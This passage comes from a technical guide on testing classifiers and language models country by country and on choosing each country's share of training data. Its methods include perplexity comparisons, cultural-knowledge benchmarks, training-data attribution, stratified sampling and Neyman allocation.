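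| Too few samples | Train with a quarter, half and all of B's samples, using several random subsets | B's error is still falling when all its samples are included |

Prevalence is the best thing to test first because it requires no new labels. The test for label conflict needs two panels per country because, as in CREHate, small panels often disagree even when they come from the same population.

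Recall can differ between countries because their mix of topics differs, even if the classifier handles each topic equally well in both. Suppose it catches 80% of racial hate and 40% of political hate everywhere. If three quarters of the hate in A is racial and the rest is political, its recall there is 70%. If the proportions are reversed in B, its recall there is 50%. Adding training posts about political hate, perhaps even from A, could narrow this gap a lot, while adding posts about racial hate from B would do little.

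Training on more of B's samples doesn't always separate these causes, because a random sample from B also adds posts on B's topics. A team can instead compare two training runs, one with extra posts from B on topics the training data already covers and one with the same number of extra posts from A on the missing topics. If the posts from B help more, the classifier probably lacks local vocabulary or other knowledge specific to B, whereas if the posts from A help more, the missing topics are more likely the problem.

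The team should also track A's error during these experiments. If it rises as B's error falls, the two countries may be labeling similar posts differently. A's error could also rise because the training set has lost useful data from A, so it is best to add B's samples without removing any of A's.

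## Testing a text generator country by country

People can mark a classifier's labels right or wrong. A generator can fail a country in more ways than that. It may find the country's own writing improbable, lack facts about the country, describe it in generic or borrowed terms, or favor other countries in its judgments. Each failure needs its own test:

| Failure | Test | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the country's writing improbable | Score comparable texts written in each country | Perplexity |
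| Lacks facts | Ask short-answer questions that people in the country have answered | Share of correct answers |
| Uses generic or borrowed descriptions | Sample many answers to one prompt, changing only the country | Shares of local, generic and borrowed answers |
| Favors other countries | Ask for a choice between equal options, in both orders | How often each country wins, and how often the model refuses |

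A generator's answer can differ from one run to the next, so a team should sample several answers to each prompt. It should also check what else the model receives with the prompt, because chat services often insert the user's location. *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (Col and Chan, 2026) found that this changes answers to questions that have nothing to do with place. Llama 3.1-8B mentioned a location in 0.04% of its answers when the prompt contained none, and in up to 31.7% when the prompt named a country. Setting the location to "Unknown" still raised the rate to as much as 2.9%, and models often treated "Unknown" as the name of a place. A control prompt should therefore leave out the location field.

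### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to the word (or piece of a word) that actually comes next. If these probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model assigns the words of a four-word text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words each time. If a local word replaces one of the words with probability 1/4, and the model assigns it only 1/64, the perplexity doubles to 8.

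*Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others* (Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi, 2024) applied this measure to English tweets from 927 local populations in 130 countries. Each population was the area within 25 km of an airport. Some topics are easier to predict than others, so the researchers chose 250 common words, such as "money" and "school", and built each sample with one tweet for each word. They scored about 86,000 samples with three sizes each of OPT and BLOOM, two families of open models from 2022.

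The table gives each country's average perplexity, in standard deviations from the worldwide mean. A negative number means the model predicted the country's tweets better than average.

| Country | OPT 2.7B | BLOOM 3B |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.17 | −1.01 |
| United Kingdom | −0.84 | −0.89 |
| Australia | −0.23 | −0.34 |
| Nigeria | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Pakistan | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| India | 1.06 | 1.13 |
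| Philippines | 1.01 | 1.52 |
| Malaysia | 1.38 | 1.16 |

The pattern was stable over time. Among 153 places with many samples, perplexity differed significantly between earlier and later tweets in only five for OPT and four for BLOOM, no more than chance would produce. The rankings were also similar for the two model families, despite their different training data. But a country average can hide large local differences. Perplexity varied far more between Indian cities than between British ones.

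The cause of the pattern is less clear. Dunn and colleagues didn't know which countries the training data came from, and they found no clear relationship between perplexity and a country's population or wealth. High perplexity could come from local grammar, unfamiliar names or words from another language. Some text is also easier to predict. English tweets from Argentina, Spain and Mongolia had lower perplexity than those from Australia, though the training data probably didn't contain more Mongolian English than Australian English. Perhaps the tweets from those three countries were simpler, or visitors wrote many of them.

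A team can partly separate these causes by training a copy of the model on some of a country's text and measuring perplexity on the rest. If perplexity falls sharply for India and barely for Australia, the model probably lacked Indian text.

### Questions about everyday life

A model can be poor at predicting a country's tweets and still answer questions about the country well. India had some of the highest perplexities in 2024, yet *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that GPT-4 answered nearly 80% of questions about India correctly, about the same as for the United States. The models it tested often did better on China, India and Japan than on Germany or Spain.

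BLEnD is a widely used test of everyday knowledge, with questions such as what schoolchildren in a country usually eat as a snack. Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, extended it to 33 pairs of a language and a country or region. For each new pair, at least five local people answered the questions without using search engines or language models. These are GPT-4.1's scores on some of the new short-answer questions, as percentages:

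| Country | Asked in English | Asked in a local language |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 85.2 | 80.8 (Mandarin) |
| Australia | 72.0 | – |
| France | 67.4 | 78.6 (French) |
| Ecuador | 61.2 | 53.2 (Spanish) |
| Ireland | 60.0 | 41.0 (Irish) |
| Egypt | 58.2 | 64.6 (Arabic) |
| Saudi Arabia | 54.4 | 61.4 (Arabic) |
| Japan | 54.0 | 66.4 (Japanese) |
| Sri Lanka | 47.4 | 38.6 (Tamil) |
| Morocco | 43.4 | 31.2 (Arabic) |

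Egypt and Morocco are both Arabic-speaking countries, but their scores differ by 15 points when the questions are in English and 33 when they are in Arabic. The language of the question can't explain the English gap, but it might explain part of the Arabic one. Scoring required an exact match after some normalization, and a Moroccan word for a dish may differ from the standard Arabic one. This kind of scoring can be far too strict; when people checked one team's Persian answers, they rated the system 18 points higher than the automatic score.

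The test format matters even more. GPT-4.1 averaged 59.5% on short-answer questions and 92.7% on multiple-choice questions. Its multiple-choice score for Morocco was 84.9%, so a team that used only that format would conclude that its model had few problems with Morocco.

Scores on old questions can also be misleading if a model was trained on them. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that the developers of Gemini and GPT-5 used the 2024 version of BLEnD in training, since some systems had perfect scores for China and nearly perfect ones for Ethiopia and Algeria. The table therefore uses only new data. The weakness of the new data is that its makers adapted existing questions to each new country instead of asking people there what was worth asking. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) criticizes the "questionable assumptions" in BLEnD's design, which moves questions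 from one country to another.

GPT-4.1 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so current scores may be higher. Newer models also seem to depend less on English. According to *The Masked Advantage* (2026), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered most culture-specific questions better in the local language. However, when Romanou and colleagues tested 24 models on region-specific exam questions, the share that a model answered correctly in English but not in the original language ranged from 9.3% to 57.5%. A team should therefore ask each question in both English and the local language before deciding that the model lacks a fact.

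### Whether larger models close the gap

In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) studied how well models of different sizes encode the locations of 39,504 places. They gave each model the question "Where is X in the world?" and fitted a simple formula to predict the place's coordinates from the model's internal numbers. Larger models did better on every continent, but their errors were more unequal across countries. Errors tended to be lower for countries named more often in the training text, but the correlation was mild.

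Their measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient, depends on relative differences. Suppose the errors for two countries fall from 10 and 20 to 2 and 6. The gap shrinks from 10 to 4, but the Gini coefficient rises by half because the larger error is now three times the smaller one instead of twice. A higher Gini coefficient therefore doesn't mean that the model got worse for any country.

Newer studies mostly support the weaker claim that larger models improve the average score without reliably closing the gap between countries. *CultureForest* (2026) tests whether models can apply social norms from 53 countries and regions. Larger models had higher average scores, but the gap between the best and worst country did not shrink, and in a true-or-false version of the test it grew. Longer reasoning before answering helped only a little and widened the gap in two of the three versions. Some of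 the measured gap is noise. With about 100 questions per country, chance alone would produce a gap of around 20 points in the true-or-false version, where GPT-5.2 had a gap of 46 points.

Two other results compare languages rather than countries. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy, the largest Gemma 3 model scored 70% in Arabic, while the smallest scored at chance. In Amharic, every model scored between 24% and 41%, whatever its size. Romanou and colleagues found that larger open models were more accurate overall, but did not find that the gap between English and other languages narrowed.

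*Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) has more encouraging results. The score for culturally appropriate answers in Arab contexts rose from 1.98 for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 3.77 for one with 27 billion parameters. That is a large improvement, but the comparison doesn't show whether other regions improved as much.

### Tracing generic and borrowed answers to training data

A model may avoid factual errors about a country and still generate little that is specific to it. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, with a method called MEMOED. They used OLMo-7B, an open model whose pretraining data, Dolma, is public and searchable, and covered 110 cultures, each identified by a country and nationality, such as "China" and "Chinese".

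The model completed sentences such as "My neighbor is Ghanaian. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". It also completed a similar prompt about what the neighbor was wearing. The researchers collected 300 completions per culture for each topic and used another language model to extract the foods and garments.

MEMOED then looks for evidence that the model learned to connect an item with a culture:

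1. It finds training documents that mention both the item and the culture.
2. It keeps a document if the two appear within 2,048 tokens of each other and the document mentions the culture at least as often as all other cultures combined. If the culture has between half as many mentions as the others and the same number, the item must appear within two sentences of it.
3. It divides the number of documents it keeps by the number of all documents that mention the item. The result is the culture's contribution score.
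4. It compares the scores of all cultures for which the model generated the item. If one culture's score is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, the item counts as memorized for that culture. For items generated for five cultures or fewer, the highest score wins if it is above 1/110.

For example, a document about kimonos that mentions Japan six times, Korea twice and China once counts toward Japan, because Japan has twice as many mentions as the others combined. With two mentions of Japan and three of Korea, it would count toward Japan only if "kimono" appeared within two sentences of "Japan".

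Cultures with more documents tended to have more memorized items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. On average, a culture had about 11 memorized foods and two memorized garments. Thirteen cultures had no memorized food, and 65 had no memorized clothing.

Most answers weren't specific to any culture. Li and colleagues called an item generic if the model produced it for at least half the cultures, as it did with chicken, rice and jeans.

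| Kind of answer | Food | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 79.2% | 91.1% |
| Memorized for the culture in the prompt | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Memorized for another culture | 11% | 4% |
| Looser version of a memorized item, such as "robe" for "kimono" | About 5% | About 3% |

Individual countries differ widely from these averages. Memorized foods made up 42% of the answers for Mexico and none for Trinidad. The table counts every answer, including repeats. Among distinct foods, 46% were memorized for some culture, but the model produced most of them rarely and repeated the generic ones often. Counting only distinct foods would make the model look much better.

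The model mostly borrowed from cultures that were common in the training data when it answered about rarer ones. The more documents a culture had on a topic, the more often its memorized items appeared in answers about other cultures, with a correlation of 0.76 for clothing and 0.72 for food. For example, the model described South Koreans wearing kimonos and Chileans eating churrasco, which it had memorized for Brazil.

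Not every generic or borrowed answer is a mistake. Many people in Trinidad wear jeans, and describing everyone in national costume would be worse. Biryani counts as borrowed from India when the model generates it for Pakistan, even though it is common there too. The useful comparison is between countries. An answer of "chicken" is harmless, but it is a problem if the model names specific dishes for Mexico and almost never does for Trinidad. Local people should judge whether the specific answers are accurate.

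The scoring rule can also miss dishes that several countries share. Suppose the model generates a dish for 20 cultures, and three neighboring countries have equally strong evidence for it while the rest have none. Each of the three scores 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, below the threshold of 2.6, so the dish doesn't count as memorized for any of them. An item generated for only six or seven cultures can't reach 2.6 even if all the evidence points to one country. Countries that share a cuisine with their neighbors may therefore appear to have fewer memorized dishes than they do.

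### Why the correlations are limited evidence

A rank correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation between cultures unexplained, and even that correlation may be partly due to factors other than the amount of text. Countries with many documents may also have more famous dishes, more restaurants abroad or more recipes in English.

Part of the correlation is built into the method. MEMOED counts an item as memorized only if enough documents connect it to the culture, so items from a culture with few documents have little chance of qualifying, whatever the model has learned. The borrowing results have the same problem, but the share of generic answers doesn't, because it depends only on what the model generated.

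The study also covers only one family of models. A second version of OLMo-7B gave consistent results, but it is closely related to the first. Results may differ for larger models, which can learn from rarer text. Developers of most leading models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis on them. A stronger test would train two copies of a small model, one with extra documents about randomly chosen countries, and compare their answers.

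### Other causes of the gap

*On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) shows that the features of a language can create a gap that looks like the result of missing data. Naous and Xu asked models to find a name in the same passages in Arabic and English. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 70B found 80.7% of Arab place names and 95.6% of Western ones. In English, it found 98.6% and 99.9%, so most of the gap disappeared.

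Many Arab names are also ordinary Arabic words, which makes them harder for models to recognize. "Makloube", for example, is the name of a dish and also means "flipped". Western names written in Arabic letters rarely have a second meaning. Models with about 70 billion parameters found roughly 70% of frequent Arab place names that have another meaning and nearly 90% of those that don't. Other names match words in languages that share the Arabic script. For example, the name of one Moroccan town is also the Persian word for "weight".

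The way models split text into tokens makes this worse. A common word that is also a name often becomes a single token, which then has to represent both. Accuracy was lowest for names made of one token, and models with very large Arabic vocabularies did especially badly on them.

Counts of place names in training data can mislead, because a name that appears a million times may mostly be used as an ordinary word. Accuracy fell on names with more than a million occurrences. The amount of data still matters, because models also did badly on names with fewer than ten occurrences. Linguistic causes also can't explain gaps that appear entirely in English, such as those in the perplexity test or MEMOED.

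Post-training is another possible cause. Developers train models to avoid offensive and stereotyped answers, and answering vaguely is a safe way to do that. In the open-ended part of *CultureForest*, most models' answers violated fewer than 1% of the relevant norms, but they often neither followed nor broke a norm. For the strictest norms, this happened about a third of the time with GPT-5.2 and half the time with some smaller models. Sahu and colleagues found that post-training data also has much less cultural content than web text.

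OLMo-7B gave mostly generic answers without any post-training, so pretraining alone can produce them. These results don't show that post-training made the answers vaguer. To measure its effect, a team can run the same prompts on a model before and after post-training and compare the share of generic answers for each country.

A model may also have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it. Among the leading models in *CultureForest*, GPT-5.2 recognized the fewest norms in a separate check but had the best true-or-false score. Including the norms in the prompt helped all the models, but they still made errors. This suggests testing a model by giving it the relevant facts about a country. If its answer is still poor, training it on more documents with those facts probably won't fix the problem.

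### Judgments between countries

*Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024) found that models gave worse ratings to places with lower socioeconomic conditions, including on subjective topics. A team can test for such favoritism by asking a model to choose between two countries when nothing relevant favors either.

*Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with 100 questions, such as whether to interview a candidate from India or one from the UK. GPT-3.5 chose a country in 95 cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25. But the study's score counts every choice as bias, whichever country the model picks. A model that picks at random therefore gets the worst possible score, while one that usually declines to choose gets a good score even if it picks the UK every time it does choose. The researchers also asked each model each question only once.

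A better test repeats each question with the candidates in both orders and counts how often each one is picked. Suppose a model picks the British candidate 90 times in 200 runs, the Indian candidate 30 times, and neither 80 times. The British candidate wins 75% of the 120 runs in which the model made a choice. If the model had just favored whichever candidate came first, the two would have won about equally often.

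The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of countries, and 197 countries form 19,306 pairs. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) used 15 countries, which form 105 pairs, and included questions with no right answer, such as which country has "better vibes".

Refusals need to be counted separately, because *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) found that refusal rates also differ by nationality and that bias scores based on the content of answers miss this. The measured bias also depends on which model judges the answers. When a Llama model was the judge, the rate of biased answers differed between nationalities by a factor of 2.4. Two Gemma models flagged nearly every answer as biased, so their results showed almost no difference between nationalities.

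More text about a country won't necessarily improve these results. If most of the new text is about wars and poverty, the model could write about the country more accurately but less favorably.

### Web search as a partial substitute

A model that can search the web doesn't need every fact in its training data. Search should help most with factual questions, as long as the answer is online and the model finds it.

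In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested three search engines and four language models with web search to see which sources they find. They wrote questions about 1,901 news events from spring 2025 in nine Latin American countries, all too recent to be in the models' training data, and varied the language of the question and the location of the user.

When users searched from their own country in its main language, 41.3% of the news sources from search engines were domestic. The share was 3.6 points lower with GPT-4o mini, 11.6 points lower with Perplexity Sonar, and in between with the other two models. Domestic sources were more common in countries with more registered websites, and they averaged more than half only in Brazil and Argentina. Countries with little text in the training data may therefore also have few local sources for a search to find.

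The study measured where the sources came from but didn't check whether the answers were right. A foreign news agency can report an election result correctly, but it may leave out what matters to local readers. The models were fairly old and mostly small, so current systems may choose sources differently.

Evidence is mixed on whether web search or document retrieval makes models more accurate. Kerche and colleagues describe an experiment by Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues in which web search made Gemini slightly more accurate on cultural questions. It also made the model more likely to choose stereotyped answers, and it didn't make open-ended stories more culturally familiar. In the BLEnD competition, one team found that retrieving documents improved answers about Japan and Ethiopia but sometimes worsened those about the UK and the US. The best short-answer system, which combined GPT-5.2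 with retrieved documents about each region, averaged 59.5%, the same as GPT-4.1 without retrieval.

A team should therefore run the factual test with search on and off, and record the accuracy of the answers and the country of each source. If search closes the accuracy gap for a country, collecting more text about those facts is less urgent. The team still has to test the model's open-ended descriptions and judgments, where finding the right fact may not be enough.

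## Choosing target shares and drawing a stratified sample

A team that knows where its model does badly still has to decide how much of the training data should come from each country. It first chooses how much each country's errors count, which sets the weights γ, and then works out which country shares α would reduce the weighted errors most. Counting every user equally doesn't mean that every user should have the same amount of training data.

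### Possible targets

| Target | How to set the shares | Fairness aim | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of speakers | Each country's fraction of the language's speakers | Every speaker has the same chance of being in the data | Small countries may have too few samples |
| Shares of expected users | Each country's fraction of likely users | The same, for the people the errors will affect | Few people use a product that works badly for them |
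| Equal shares | The same number from each country | Every country counts equally | People in large countries count for much less |
| Minimum per country | A fixed number each, with another rule for the rest | Every country reaches a basic standard | Enough samples don't guarantee enough accuracy |
| Lowest average error | The formula below | Every mistake counts equally | Requires estimates of how error falls with data |
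| Lowest worst-country error | More samples where error is highest | The worst-off country does as well as possible | Can use up the budget where data helps least |

The best reference population is usually the expected users for a product, and all speakers of the language for a dataset that anyone may use. Current users are a poor substitute for expected users. If a product barely works in Nigeria, it will have few Nigerian users, and a target based on current users will keep Nigeria's share small.

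The amount of text a country produces is an even worse guide. *Mapping Languages* (2020) found a correlation of at most 0.43 between a country's population and its number of words in a large web corpus. Population predicts the amount of text better when adjusted for internet access and income per person, but a target that included income would give people in rich countries more weight.

*Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) weights each language by its number of speakers raised to a power between 0 and 1, which allows compromises between counting people and counting groups. A power of 1 prioritized improvements in languages such as Mandarin and Hindi. Intermediate powers favored large but poorly served languages such as Amharic and Yoruba, and powers near 0 favored very small ones such as North Sami.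 The same method works for countries, but it sets the weights γ, not the data shares.

### The shares that minimize average error

In the scaling law from "Predicting error from sample counts", only the term σ²n_g^(−p) depends on a country's own samples. If the total number of samples is fixed, the other terms stay the same whatever the shares. An extra sample from a country then lowers the average error by an amount proportional to

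γσ² / α^(p+1)

If this amount is larger for country B than for country A, replacing one of A's samples with one of B's lowers the average. At the best shares, it must therefore be the same for every country. Solving for α gives the result that Rolf and colleagues proved:

α_g = (γ_gσ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) / [the sum of the same expression over all countries]

Suppose countries A, B and C have 70%, 20% and 10% of the users, σ is the same in all three, and p = 1. The exponent is then 1/2, so the target shares are proportional to the square roots of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which are about 0.84, 0.45 and 0.32. Dividing each by their sum gives target shares of about 52%, 28% and 20%, so C's target share is about twice its share of users.

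The next table compares these shares with two simpler targets for a dataset of 3,000 samples, with σ² = 30. It shows only the part of the error that depends on a country's own samples.

| Shares of A, B and C | Error in A | Error in B | Error in C | Average for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as users (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 1.4% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| Formula (0.52, 0.28, 0.20) | 1.9% | 3.6% | 5.1% | 2.6% |
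| Equal (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

Small countries get a larger share of the sample than their share of users because the first samples from a country help most. If samples are allocated in proportion to users, country A gets 2,100 and country C gets 300. One more sample from C then helps a seventh as many people as one more from A. But when p = 1, the gain per sample is inversely proportional to the square of the sample count, so the sample from C lowers the error for each person 49 times as much and its total benefit is seven times as large.

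In this example, matching the users and sampling equally give the same average error but very different errors for C. Rolf and colleagues also proved that, when σ is the same everywhere, the formula gives every group whose population share is average or smaller at least that share of the sample.

The recommended shares depend on p and σ. With p = 0.5, they would be 0.59, 0.25 and 0.16. They approach the shares of users as p approaches 0, and equal shares as p grows. With p = 1, C's share would rise from 0.20 to 0.33 if σ² were four times as large in C as elsewhere.

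Small errors in the target shares raise the average in the table only slightly. Using the shares for p = 0.5 when p is really 1 raises it by less than 2% of its value. But giving C only 1% of the data, and dividing the rest between A and B in the same proportions as before, more than quadruples it.

### When the formula's assumptions fail

The formula requires p to be the same for every country, but in Rolf and colleagues' fits it often wasn't. When p differs, the best shares have no simple formula and change with the size of the dataset. The formula also assumes that every country has enough samples for the law to apply, that other countries' samples are all equally useful, and that a fixed amount of error would remain even with unlimited data. The last assumption fails when countries label the same text differently.

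Rolf and colleagues add that a very large recommended share for a small group is a reason to investigate why the group needs so much data. The group's labels may be unreliable, or a different model may suit it better.

The formula also requires samples to cost the same in every country. If costs differ, γσ² becomes γσ²/c, where c is the cost of one sample, and the result gives relative sample counts. With p = 1, a country whose samples cost four times as much gets half as many as an otherwise identical country.

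*Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets* (Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues, 2022) gives an invented example about satellite images in which labeling costs differ between countries and images from one country improve performance in others. A researcher has a budget of 1,000 to label images from four countries. Each image costs 2 to label in country 3 and 1 elsewhere, and an image from another country is 30% as useful as a typical local one. Labeling 200 images from each country gives an average performance score of 18.8. The plan with the highest average, 21.4, labels 500 images each from countries 1 and 4 and none from countries 2 and 3. Country 2 does slightly better under this plan than under equal sampling, but country 3 does worse.

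The plan's heavy reliance on the 30% figure is a good reason to set a minimum number of samples per country. If the true figure were 5%, countries 2 and 3 would score about 7 under this plan, compared with 11 and 15 under equal sampling. However, the minimum can't be too high. With 40 countries and 10,000 samples, a minimum of 250 each would use up the whole dataset.

### Minimizing the worst-country error

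If error falls with data in the same way in every country, equal shares minimize the worst-country error, as in the table above. Otherwise, a team can keep adding samples from whichever country currently has the highest error. *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (2020) uses this rule to select training samples for groups in general. In the satellite example, the rule raises the lowest score from 16.7 under equal sampling to 18.8 and lowers the other three countries' scores from 19.5 to 18.8.

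The rule works badly when the worst-off group barely benefits from more data. Cai and colleagues also simulated genetic risk scores for people of European and African ancestry. Their settings don't reflect real trends, but under them the scores were less useful for the European group at every sample size, so the rule always sampled that group. Going from 500 to 5,000 samples improved the result by only 0.29 for the European group, compared with 0.62 for the African group. Someone who strictly favors the worst-off group could accept the smaller gain. A team with a less strict view can stop adding samples from a country once the error for that country stops falling.

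### Similar formulas in current training

Developers of multilingual models often use a similar formula to set shares for languages, with the amount of available text in place of population. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes this method, called temperature sampling, in which a language's share is proportional to its word count raised to a power. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a speech recognition project, raises hours of audio to the power 0.5, and *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) raises the amount of text to the power 0.3.

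A power of 0.5 looks like Rolf and colleagues' formula with p = 1, but can give a very different result. Suppose country B has 20% of a language's speakers and 1% of its text, and country A has the rest. With a power of 0.5, B's share is 33% if the team starts from speakers and 9% if it starts from text. Temperature sampling starts from text, so it reduces the existing imbalance without accounting for how many speakers each country has.

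### Drawing the sample

Stratified sampling turns target shares into a dataset:

1. Multiply the total size by each target share to get the country's quota.
2. Assign every available sample to one country, or to a separate group if its country is unknown.
3. Divide countries into smaller groups, or strata, where differences within a country are likely to affect errors.
4. Remove duplicates and draw samples at random from each stratum until its quota is full.
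5. Record how many samples were available and how many the team drew, so that others can calculate weights later.

Random sampling matters because the easiest posts to find are often the most popular or come from a few very active accounts. Limiting the number of samples per author or website also helps.

Strata within a country can be regions, dialects or topics. Without them, a Nigerian quota could consist mostly of posts from Lagos. The choice between proportional and equal shares also arises within a country. *Dolphin-CN-Dialect* (2026), a speech recognition project for Chinese dialects, notes that proportional sampling mostly selects standard Mandarin, while equal sampling can make a model memorize very small datasets. As a compromise, it samples in proportion to dataset size raised to a power between 0 and 1.

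The number of strata grows quickly with each added division. Twenty countries with five regions per country and four topics per region make 400 strata, so a dataset of 10,000 samples would average 25 per stratum. It is better to use only the divisions that error tests have shown to matter, such as the targets of hate in a hate speech dataset.

A country may have too few samples to fill its quota. In a dataset of 10,000 samples with the shares from the formula, C's quota is 2,000. If only 1,200 samples from C are available, the team can use them all and divide the other 8,800 between A and B in the ratio 52 to 28, which gives 5,720 from A and 3,080 from B. C's share is then 12%. To keep C's share at 20%, the team can instead shrink the whole dataset to 6,000.

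Shrinking the dataset is usually worse, because C has 1,200 samples either way and the model has less text from which to learn what the countries have in common. The exception is when A's samples make the model perform worse on C, for example because annotators in the two countries disagree. The team can also repeat C's samples or give them more weight, but only new data adds information about C.

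**Unknown countries.** Adding samples of unknown origin can move country shares away from their targets. If a team adds 5,000 of them to a dataset of 10,000 in which C has 20%, C's true share could be anywhere from 13% to 47%. For a classifier, where labeling is the main cost, the budget is usually better spent on posts with a known country. In pretraining, excluding all text of unknown origin would discard too much, so the team can keep it as a separate stratum with a fixed share and check a random sample by hand.

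### Sources that mix countries

Stratified sampling works best when the team knows a sample's country before paying for it. Sometimes it can only choose a source, such as an international forum, and finds out the authors' countries afterward. Harding, Singh and Kandasamy (2026), in *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources*, studied this problem for groups in general. They measure a plan by its effective sample size:

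effective sample size = n / (γ₁²/α₁ + γ₂²/α₂ + …)

This equals n when the data matches the population and is smaller otherwise. In their example, a researcher with $1,000 wants to estimate the average body mass index in a state where 25% of adults are physically active. A rural clinic charges $2 per measurement, and its patients have the same mix of active and inactive people as the state. An urban clinic charges $1, but 80% of its patients are active.

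Using only the rural clinic gives 500 measurements and an effective sample size of 500, while using only the urban one gives 1,000 measurements but an effective size of about 346. The best plan is to take 424 rural and 152 urban measurements, for an effective size of about 529. The researcher then has to average each group separately and weight each average by the group's population share.

A cheap source with the wrong mix can therefore be worth including, though here including it is only a 6% improvement over matching the population. The method also assumes that people in the same group are alike across sources. This is doubtful for countries, since Kenyans on an international forum may write differently from Kenyans on a local one.

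### Neyman allocation

In 1934, the statistician Jerzy Neyman described how to divide a survey sample among strata to estimate an overall average as precisely as possible. Under Neyman allocation, each stratum's share of the sample is proportional to γ × s, where γ is the stratum's share of the population and s is the standard deviation of the answers within it, so a stratum gets more of the sample if it is larger or its answers vary more.

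This is useful for test sets. Suppose a team wants to estimate a classifier's average error and expects error rates of 5% in A and 20% in B and C. The standard deviation of a result that is either right or wrong is √(e(1 − e)), where e is the error rate, so it is 0.22 in A and 0.40 in B and C. With user shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, the test set should have 56% of its posts from A, 29% from B and 15% from C.

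Neyman allocation and Rolf and colleagues' formula look alike but have different purposes. When standard deviations are equal, Neyman allocation samples each country in proportion to its population, because an error in a small country's estimate barely changes the overall average. Rolf and colleagues' formula gives small countries more samples than their share of the population because the model has to work for the people there. For the same reason, a team that wants a reliable error rate for each country should use similar sample sizes everywhere instead of Neyman allocation.

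*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) derives a related rule for sampling training data from two groups. As in Neyman allocation, the group with noisier outcomes gets more samples, because each of its samples is less informative.

### Geographically balanced web corpora

Dunn and Adams used country targets to build 50 corpora in 48 languages from 423 billion words of Common Crawl web text. Each country's target was its share of the language's estimated online population. The published procedure removes 1,000 words from the country that most exceeds its target, and repeats this until the corpus reaches the desired size, 1 or 2 billion words. It never cuts a country below 1 million words.

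The procedure can only remove text, so Dunn and Adams left the 24 corpora with less than a billion words unbalanced and reported where their text came from. They also divided English into three corpora, one for countries such as the US and the UK, one for countries such as India and Nigeria, and one for the rest of the world. In a single corpus, the countries in the first group would have had small shares.

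Balancing greatly reduced Spain's dominance of the Spanish corpus, from which a random sample would otherwise have come almost entirely from Spain. But the final shares are often far from population shares:

| Corpus | Largest shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Spain, Cuba, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru, 9.2–9.3% each | Ecuador 3.5%, Guatemala 1.7% |
| English, first group | Ireland 25.0%, Canada 25.0%, US 24.5%, UK 22.7% | New Zealand 2.3%, Australia 0.5% |
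| English, second group | India 39.0%, Singapore 18.8% | Nigeria 8.3%, Pakistan 7.6% |

Ireland has slightly more text than the United States, and Cuba has slightly more than Mexico. A shortage of text can't explain this, since Dunn and Adams also published separate corpora with over a billion words of American English and 746 million words of Mexican Spanish. The nearly identical shares seem to come from a common upper limit for large countries rather than from population targets. Users of the "balanced" corpora should therefore calculate the representation ratios instead of relying on that label.

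The balanced corpora differ from ordinary ones. Dunn and Adams compared them with web corpora from 2017 and found that word frequencies were less similar for the second English group (a rank correlation of 0.61) than for the first (0.71). They also trained simple models of word meaning on the balanced corpora and compared them with existing models trained on the 2017 corpora. For each of 1,000 common words, they listed the ten words that each model placed closest in meaning. For most languages, only 16–22% of the words in the two lists combined appeared in both. Some of these differences may come from how the corpora were collected and cleaned. Dunn and Adams didn't test whether models trained on the balanced text make fewer errors for any country.

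### Planning from a pilot sample

A team can use a small pilot sample to estimate how quickly error falls in each country with more data, and then plan a larger collection. Rolf and colleagues did this for book genres in the Goodreads experiment described in "Predicting error from sample counts", with ten pilots of 2,500 reviews per genre. For each pilot, they drew a new training set with the recommended shares and compared it with one that matched the population (38% history and 62% fantasy) and one with equal shares.

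On average, the pilot-based shares gave the lowest error on the worst genre at every dataset size, without raising the average error. But the recommended shares varied widely. The table shows them for one genre, along with the best share the researchers found by trying every whole percentage.

| New reviews | Recommended share across ten pilots | Best share in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.02–4% | 1% |
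| 10,000 | 0.01–5% | 6% |
| 20,000 | 0.005–14% | 3% |
| 40,000 | 0.002–82% | 7% |

At the low end, 0.002% of 40,000 reviews is less than one review. A team has only one pilot, so it could get either extreme without knowing it. The good average result therefore gives weak support for following a single recommendation.

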